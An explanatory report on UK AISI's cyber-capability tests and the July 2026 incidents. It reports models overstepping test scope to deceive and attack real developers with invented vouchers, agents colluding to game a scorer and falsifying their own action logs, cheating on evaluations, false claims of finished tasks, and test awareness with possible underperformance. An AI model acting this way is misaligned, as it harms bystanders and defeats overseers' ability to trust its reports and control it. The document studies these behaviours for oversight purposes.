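Even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world. Models attempt the parts separately and mostly in simplified environments, whereas a real cloud company might notice the activity and close the account. AISI adds that such a score would not show that a model would try to replicate unasked, which is a question about propensity.

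AISI designed RepliBench mainly to support the opposite conclusion, that a model which can't do the parts probably can't do the whole. This reasoning is sounder, but it can still fail, for example if a person helps with the part the model can't do. The RepliBench paper mentions human assistance as one way self-replication could soon emerge.

Not every failure showed a lack of ability. Some models identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue. Others skipped parts that looked unethical, or reported that they had finished a task without doing anything. A government needs to know how many failures were refusals before it treats the failures as reassuring.

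### Why AISI builds tests that models fail

A test stops measuring progress once every good model passes it, and models have improved very quickly on AISI's cyber tests. In late 2023, models completed 9% of its apprentice-level tasks, which suit people with less than a year's experience. By late 2025, they completed 50%. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at those tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Models also improved on software tasks. They almost never completed tasks of an hour or more in late 2023, but by mid-2025 they completed over 40%.

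A test that every current model fails is still useful, because the first pass shows when models gained a new ability. If the test has many steps, testers can also track models' progress toward passing. For a body that wants early warning of risks just beyond the frontier, such a test is worth building before anyone needs it.

AISI also wanted more realistic tests. Its early ones were mostly capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden item. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these challenges lacked realism and complexity and contained little of the monitoring that defenders use. They also test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore began building *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model can attempt a whole attack.

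| Results published | Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
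| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

### The Last Ones

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It averaged 22 steps over its ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

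AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview and repeated the tests. Successes on The Last Ones rose from three to six, but this is weak evidence of improvement, because with ten attempts per version, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which is stronger evidence because no model had done so before. AISI pointed out that large gains can come from a later version of the same model. A government's pre-release tests of an early version may therefore be a poor guide to the model that customers eventually get.

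The Last Ones was an easy target in several ways. The models began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it was inside, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI also expected that ranges without defences would stop showing differences between the best models, so it started building harder ones.

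### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months on "Zero Energy", its hardest range so far. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had strong security controls, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. The NCSC's review found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

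AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. One GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, the head of AISI.

GPT-6 Astra went on sale in early September. AISI spent five months building the range. If it finished shortly before testing GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, a model that could solve the range was probably on sale before the range was finished.

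The two Astra models had the same success rate, but the newer one was faster and cheaper to run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Time and cost can therefore still show progress after the success rate has reached 100%.

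AISI gave the models a goal and no hints. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to check them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This behaviour may matter more than the success count for forecasting what the next models can do. A model can solve a range with a planted weakness by recognising something familiar, but here it had to work out a route that AISI did not know about.

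AISI's technical report lists many caveats. The range had automatic protection but no security team to notice an attack and respond. The testers had switched off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and the machines lacked recent security updates. Unlike most organisations' networks, the test network was small and had no cloud services or real users. The NCSC's Peter Haigh added in Infosecurity Magazine that the results gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

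The main caveat is that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. AISI called this starting position "assumed compromise", according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The results are therefore poor evidence of whether a model could get into such a network from outside, but better evidence of what it could do once inside. If all three models started from the same position, the error doesn't explain why both Astra models always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI plans to test starting points inside and outside the network separately in the next version.

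GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which suggests with 95% confidence that it would solve this range at least 78% of the time. The runs show that its success was not just luck, but they all used the same network, so they don't measure how many other networks the model would defeat.

A government needs a variety of targets for that. Irregular, the security company that also builds simulated networks, tested GPT-6 Astra on many challenges, some of them involving real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenge. The improvement was still large, but much smaller than Zero Energy's change from total failure to total success.

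### Where the measurements go wrong

Testers can underestimate a model if they don't elicit its best performance. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task has this effect, but AISI chose it deliberately because success rates without it were too high to calculate time horizons. On its early ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and models were still improving when they reached that limit. Recent models gain the most from a larger allowance, so the 2.5 million limit probably makes progress look slower and each model look weaker. In a later study, AISI found that raising such limits changed how fast frontier models appeared to improve.

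The software around a model, called a *scaffold*, also affects its score. A scaffold can let the model use tools or break its work into smaller parts. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised average success on a well-known set of software problems by almost 40% over the best model in a basic scaffold. A body that tests a model in its first week with a simple scaffold may miss what users will be able to do with it six months later.

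Other problems make models look more dangerous than they are. A simulated network without a security team is easier to attack than a real network with a good one. Models also cheat, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the right answer by a shortcut the testers overlooked gets credit for a skill it may not have. To rule this out, someone has to check how the model reached the answer, which takes much longer than counting passes.

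AISI switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so the results don't apply to the public versions. But for a government planning a year ahead, a test without safeguards is probably more useful than one with them, because *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, are not far behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap holds, an open-weight model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities would appear between January and April 2027, and its users could remove any safeguards it came with.

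Models are also getting better at recognising tests. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found more signs of test awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in a closed environment on its own research platform, and the agent identified the institute by name despite measures to prevent this.

A model that recognises a test might refuse the task or deliberately underperform. It can't fake an ability it lacks, so a high score remains good evidence of ability unless the model cheated. Low scores become weaker evidence, and governments rely on them when they want to say a model is safe to release.

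### How well the trends foresaw the next models

AISI's trends correctly predicted that capabilities would improve but underestimated how fast. AISI replaced its November 2025 estimate of eight months with 4.7 months after only three months, and the models of spring 2026 outpaced that estimate too. The prediction about Zero Energy also underestimated the speed of progress. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI acknowledged that progress in 2026 had exceeded its forecasts even though it kept revising them upwards.

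Repeated errors in one direction suggest a cause other than chance. A doubling time is an average over past models, so when progress accelerates, the average is out of date as soon as AISI calculates it. The token limit may have lowered the estimates further. AISI had also described its eight-month figure as an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter, but a minister quoting the figure in a speech could easily leave that out.

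Assuming that progress will always beat the trend would be risky. The evidence for the spring jump rests heavily on six long tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges. Acceleration can also stop. Someone who had extrapolated the fall in doubling time from eight months to 4.7 would soon be predicting a doubling every few weeks, which nobody has observed. A sensible compromise for a government planning its cyber defences is to treat the latest published doubling time as the slow end of the likely range, at least until AISI's forecasts start to overestimate progress.

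AISI deserves some credit for its failed prediction about Zero Energy, because the prediction was clear enough to be proved wrong. Including a probability would have made it more useful. If AISI had given a 10% chance of a solution in 2026, its Brier score, where lower is better, would have been 0.81, compared with 0.25 for someone who answered 50%. Ministers could use a public record of such scores to judge how much weight to give the next forecast.

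Even an accurate trend can't show when models will acquire a particular dangerous skill. AISI stated that its evidence did not show when AI would reach any given threshold. Average performance can rise smoothly while success at a long task changes suddenly. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in about 3% of attempts, while one that is right 99% of the time completes it in about 72%. Real models can often recover from a mistake, but the same effect may help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and a model released in September always did.

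A government that counts only completed attacks may get no warning before a model starts to succeed regularly. Counting the steps each model completes makes a warning more likely. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average but never finished the attack.

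## Incidents during testing and what they revealed

A cyber range measures what a model can do when testers tell it to attack. In July 2026, some models that AISI was testing on its ranges also targeted people on the real internet, though nobody had told them to.

An incident like this is a different kind of evidence from a test result because nobody designed it to happen. A sceptic can object that the testers set up the scenario to produce the behaviour, as Apollo did in 2023 when it got GPT-4 to lie about insider trading. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes success in a capability test as a lower bound, because the system can do at least that much, though perhaps not in other contexts. An incident sets a similar lower bound for propensity, because a model that deceives a stranger while working on something else will at least sometimes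 deceive people without being asked to.

Incidents don't provide a clean comparison. RAND could compare teams with and without a chatbot, but someone investigating an incident has only one sequence of events, in which several things went wrong at once. Investigators also see only the cases that somebody noticed, and they often don't know how many times the same model did nothing unusual under the same conditions, though AISI did know how many runs it had started.

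### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI had run seven models 122 times in total to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test machines. Staff found that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all the runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August.

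| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, the agent mistook two software developers for part of the exercise. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent spent 34 hours trying to get its code into a program one of them maintained. It invented people who vouched for the code and pressed the maintainer to approve it. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it.

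The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment, and AISI found no resulting harm. But a deception campaign that began in a government test had targeted the maintainer, who presumably did not know this until AISI and GitHub, which hosts the program, notified the people affected. AISI acknowledged that several attempts had failed narrowly, because of an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

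Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, but The Hacker News notes that these are counts, not rates, and that AISI had not established that it tested the two models under matching conditions. Runs are a better unit than actions because one agent took most of the actions. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If the conditions were the same and the runs independent, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. However, the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

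AISI attributed part of the behaviour to its own mistakes. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond the task to solve the challenge. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had no monitoring designed to watch runs in real time. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters, as it usually does in capability tests. The faulty prompts do not fully explain the behaviour, because it also occurred in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

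It is also uncertain whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real, according to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison. The agent's written reasoning contains evidence both ways. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the agent ruled out one method early on because real-world harm was "completely off the table". Later it concluded that the consequences of its attack were "genuine", and carried on.

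### The pause and the repairs

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. On 1 October it announced that it had made the changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could restart most of its testing that week (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

AISI now requires testers to justify internet access, which they previously got by default. It also introduced live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a run's scope. It revised how it designs tests and their environments, now assuming that a capable model may exceed its remit, and promised extra checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. AISI also searched its archives for similar behaviour it might have missed. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 old test records, according to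 iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

About nine weeks passed between the alert and the announcement. At AISI's February estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of cyber task that models can complete would grow by more than a third in that time. The institute continued some testing, including its work on GPT-6 Astra. The repaired tests may understate what a model could do for a real attacker, who has the whole internet, because they confine the agent tightly. A restricted or simulated internet may also be easier for a model to recognise as a test. Still, a government body can hardly keep running tests that might lead to attacks on its own citizens.

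### What happened when AISI changed the facts

AISI then tried to provide some of the comparisons that the incident lacked. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the most serious case, changing one detail at a time in what the model had been told about its target.

An agent that works for many hours produces more text than it can process at once, so the software around it replaces the history with a summary from time to time. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information. Each one suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it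 was within the scope of the test. A simulator without internet access produced all the responses to the model's actions, so the replays could not affect anybody.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay the researchers observed. They then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in three of 25 replays.

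Facts about the target therefore changed what Mythos 5 said, but a direct prohibition usually stopped it from attacking, cutting the attack rate from 100% to 12%. With only 25 replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Developers would normally put such a rule in the original instructions, where it might have more effect on a model than in a summary. AISI had given no such instruction in July. A one-sentence prohibition would probably have prevented much of the trouble, but nobody should rely on it.

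Järviniemi and colleagues also read the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often justified an attack by arguing that the maintainer was part of the exercise, and its arguments were often bad. In one, it inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding tools that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers who use those tools keep the same kind of file. The researchers listed 15 types of argument that they considered clearly invalid. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and they found no such argument for the conclusion that the maintainer was real. They saw this one-sidedness as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which a model convinces itself that its approach is acceptable.

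That explanation is plausible, but a model that has met thousands of artificial exercises in training may instead expect the next one to be artificial too, and argue badly for something it already assumes. In the replays that assumption was correct, because the maintainer was simulated, so it is hard to convert the results into a rate for real situations. The researchers sensibly recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation, because in July Mythos 5 wrote the same about real people.

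Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The finding depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and what they did was clear in just three models, all of them Anthropic's. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to mean much. In separate simulations published on 28 September, AISI had found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

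Anthropic cooperated with the study and published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. The analysis confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs. In Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

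Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models did better, and gives improved training and awareness of being tested as the two possible explanations. AISI's researchers thought that awareness might partly explain the good record of Opus 5.5, the only model in their comparison that did not show the problem. If they are right, its restraint in a replay is poor evidence of how it would behave in an ordinary job.

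Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but it still considered the failures worth studying because they were not necessarily specific to cyber tests (The Indian Express). But Järviniemi and colleagues note that in an earlier incident, by Anthropic's own analysis, one of its monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 was doing, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

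### METR's six days at OpenAI

In the other large incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal cyber test. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and, in unusual detail, the terms on which they worked.

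The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 complete records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the models, worth roughly $400,000 in this case.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR concluded that about 1,200 of them had communicated and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents joined even though they had identified it as outside their tasks. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass without solving the task as intended. Many had mistakenly been given an impossible task, and they also treated a check that OpenAI had not included as a risk.

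Some agents had also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the records it examined. That is a modest share, but this kind of investigation relies almost entirely on those records, and a more capable agent might falsify more of them or do it better.

OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model that it used only internally. This is an example of the problem AISI raised in its letter to Burnham, that governments may be late to learn about companies' real capabilities.

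METR's investigation was limited mostly to 7 to 13 July. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the company's internal investigation and planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and so did not confirm its claims. A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data. The rest was far too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as "often-unreliable".

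OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where noted in the report. METR also acknowledged that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their substantive claims.

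OpenAI gave METR more access than its original terms required. It had planned for two days on site but twice invited the investigators back, the second time with a fuller set of records after METR had pointed out gaps. OpenAI could have refused this extra access. An investigator with legal powers would not have to worry about how its tone might affect the next invitation. METR has since reached an eight-week agreement with Anthropic that lets METR's investigators see records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees about confidential matters (Anthropic).

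### Have future risks arrived, or were the tests careless?

Some observers think these cases settle an old argument, because a risk that officials described in 2023 as a matter for later models is now present. The title of the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* expresses this view. AISI wrote that it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, and that this kind of deception had been largely theoretical until recently.

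Others attribute the incidents mostly to bad test set-ups. The case for this is strong, and much of it comes from AISI itself. Obsolete praised the institute's openness but asked why AISI was running cyber tests on the open internet without better live monitoring four days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Tasks that were impossible, or seemed so, contributed to the incidents at both AISI and OpenAI.

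Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations, all during tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Obsolete identifies the partner as the security company Irregular, and reports that OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake involving its models.

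Bad set-ups explain how the agents reached real people, but not why an agent then chose to deceive them, or why Mythos 5 kept attacking in replays after it had been told the truth about its target. The carelessness is also not very comforting, because plenty of businesses will give an agent internet access, a hard task and incomplete instructions. Even AISI, which has its own security team, noticed the behaviour only on 28 July, three days after it began.

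The better argument for caution is that testers had asked all these agents to hack something. An agent that is told to break into one network and attacks another has misjudged a boundary. That departs less from its instructions than hacking while preparing a tax return would. The developers' filters were also off.

The available rates don't settle the matter because they depend on the conditions in which a model runs. After its first review missed a case, Anthropic searched about 481 million records, mostly of tests and training, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That suggests such behaviour is very rare across everything a developer runs, but most of those runs probably gave the model no opportunity to reach an outsider. Under AISI's conditions, Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five.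 Forecasting how often models will misbehave would therefore require predicting which conditions will become common.

AISI could get better evidence by comparing Mythos 5's runs with faulty prompts against its runs with correct ones. It could also repeat the challenges in simulation with solvable tasks and a clear rule against involving outsiders. If unsanctioned attacks almost disappeared, and remained rare when models did not suspect a test, careless set-ups would seem to be the main cause. Tasks unrelated to hacking would be even more informative, because AISI's follow-up covered only cyber tests. If agents deceived strangers while doing office work with the normal safeguards on, it would be hard to blame the testers.

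Neither comparison would show what causes the behaviour. METR argues that a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, should establish whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause (The Decoder). Only the developers hold the records that could show whether training played a role. If training has rewarded agents for finishing a task by any available means, stricter test environments will protect bystanders without changing the agents, and the next model trained in the same way will probably have the same tendency.

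## Developers' own data and the prospect of AI that builds AI

Developers also hold most of the evidence on whether AI could soon build better AI. By late 2026, British officials were treating this prospect, called recursive self-improvement, as the main risk just beyond the frontier. A government can test how well a released model attacks a network, but it relies on what a company chooses to share to learn how much of the company's research the model is doing.

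People define self-improvement differently, so they can disagree about whether it has started even when they agree on the facts. AISI uses the term only when no human is involved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, defines it as any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. Self-improvement is already happening by OpenAI's definition, but it may not have begun by AISI's, since Inc. Russia reported that Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.

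The danger is greatest under AISI's definition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI systems. If a model builds its own successor, a flaw its developers missed could pass to the next model, and fewer people would be involved who might catch it.

### The argument of AISI's letter

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute, made the official case in a four-page letter to Andy Burnham dated 29 November 2026. They drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations.

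Their argument starts from the amount of AI research that AI already does. Inc. Russia reports that in August, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of the company's research. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed agents that did almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

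De Zoete and Burnikell thought that using AI to develop AI could substantially speed up progress as early as 2027. If AI eventually did all the work, changes that used to take years might take much less time. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times.

Their most persuasive point is that if agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give the checking to other AI systems, and any mistakes those systems miss could affect later models. This could happen without full automation. OpenAI's figures show how quickly people could fall behind. A researcher who can just keep up with half a day of agent work could check only about 9% of 5.7 days' worth (0.5 ÷ 5.7). METR's investigators had this problem at OpenAI in the summer, when they had to give much of their analysis to AI agents they considered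 unreliable.

HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern* reports that, according to the letter, no known method can fully ensure that AI checkers do what they are meant to. This makes checking by AI more worrying. AISI therefore concluded, while acknowledging high uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them.

AISI did not claim to know when progress would accelerate or by how much. It said progress could be slowed by shortages of computing power and training data, and by models' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their own. That inability could matter a great deal, because when an experiment fails, a researcher has to decide whether the idea was wrong or the code had a bug, and a bad decision can waste months of work.

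AISI also acknowledged that much of its data came from the developers' internal assessments. Even if the figures are accurate, they measure only how much work AI does at these companies, while the conclusion depends on how much that work speeds up the research.

### How the companies make their figures

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
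| OpenAI tasks of 2–4 hours that agents complete alone | 23% (March) | 46% (October) | OpenAI's estimates |
| OpenAI tasks of 4–8 hours that agents complete alone | 13% (March) | 35% (October) | OpenAI's estimates |
| Agent workdays per OpenAI researcher per day | 0.5 (start of year or May) | 5.7 (October) | OpenAI's internal measurements |
| Median daily agent use per OpenAI researcher, at list prices | About $1,500 (September) | $2,400 (October) | OpenAI's internal measurements |

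Claude "leads" a piece of research if it does most of the work while a person supervises. In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. This is a practical way to rate a lot of work, but a model may credit Claude with work that the supervising researcher directed. It could also make the opposite mistake, and outsiders can't tell which is more common.

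A government could check this fairly cheaply. If independent experts rated 300 randomly chosen tasks and found that Claude led 26% of them, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Anthropic would have to show the experts the tasks, including some it would rather keep secret, and everyone would need to agree beforehand on what "leading" meant.

The index can also rise sharply after a modest improvement. Suppose Claude used to do 45% of the work on every task and now does 55%. If leading a task means doing more than half the work, the share of tasks it leads would jump from zero to 100%. Anthropic's real tasks vary much more, but the same effect may explain part of the rise. The growth rate is also unsuitable for forecasting, because a share that rose from 1% to 26% in six months would, at the same rate, pass 100% in less than three more.

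OpenAI uses different measures. On 6 September, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The announcement came in an earlier report with the same main title as the November update, *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI defined the intern as a system that could do clearly specified research work under human direction, including jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, however, its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. The two claims are compatible, because an intern gets help and the definition doesn't specify a success rate. But a minister who had read only the September announcement would probably expect too much of the agents.

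An agent workday is eight hours of continuous work by an AI agent, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The unit measures effort, so a day spent on a hopeless approach counts as much as a day spent solving the problem. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Some of those agents may well have been trying different solutions to the same problem, and the researcher would use only one of them.

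Published accounts also disagree about when the growth began. Inc. Russia's summary of AISI's letter dates the figure of half a workday to the start of the year, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports an elevenfold rise since May. Agent use doubled about every 2.6 months if the rise took nine months, but about every six weeks if it took five, so extrapolating the figure requires settling the start date first.

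The spending figures are probably the easiest to misread. OpenAI valued its researchers' agent use at the prices it charges customers, which may be well above what the computing costs the company. The heaviest users also raise the average considerably: OpenAI reported that a researcher at the 90th percentile used agents to the value of $23,000 a day in October, almost ten times the median.

### What the success rates leave out

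OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) contrasted the agents' skill at watching tests with their weakness at core software engineering.

Because of these differences, the overall success rate can rise when people give agents different work, even if the agents haven't improved. Suppose researchers used agents only for monitoring and for the hardest coding. The overall rate would be about 30% if monitoring made up 10% of the tasks, and about 47% if it made up 40%. Infobae reports that OpenAI has warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain some of the improvement.

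The change could also hide progress, because researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder problems, which would lower its success rate. Giving every new model the same set of tasks would avoid both errors. OpenAI could keep such a set and let an outside body choose some of the tasks, so that OpenAI could not train its models on all of them.

The company also asked its researchers where the main ideas for its newest models came from. Those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all of the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still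 credited people with every idea they named.

These interviews are more relevant to self-improvement than the spending figures, because if AI begins to supply ideas as well as labour, researchers are likely to notice before most usage statistics show it. However, researchers' memories are imperfect, and they may prefer to take the credit themselves. One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

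### Has research become faster?

The evidence so far suggests that AI has made research somewhat faster, though by much less than the growth in agent use might imply. Anthropic has reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. This evidence is useful because an AI company has little commercial reason to play down how much its product helps.

The finding is consistent with the 26% figure. Suppose all of Anthropic's research tasks used to take equally long, and Claude now did the tasks it leads instantly. If the rest took as long as before, the whole programme would take 74% of its former time and run about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, the company would also have to do the remaining tasks in about a third less time.

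A survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research division suggests a similar benefit. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team to keep the best coding agents for three months. If that was the most they would give up, 60 people with agents were worth about 100 without them, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, and employees may overrate a tool their company makes.

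Measuring the resulting models is a more direct test. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index and estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on it since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. That is about 17% faster, but differences between the two versions or periods could explain it. Agent use grew elevenfold during 2026.

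The technology writer Ramez Naam made a sceptical case in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The November update weakens his case, because the estimated success rate for tasks of two to four hours had doubled since March, but it doesn't refute him, since researchers had chosen to delegate those tasks. Faster research may also take time to produce better models. Much of the growth in agent use came too late to have a large effect on the models OpenAI released in the autumn.

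### Would the improvements compound?

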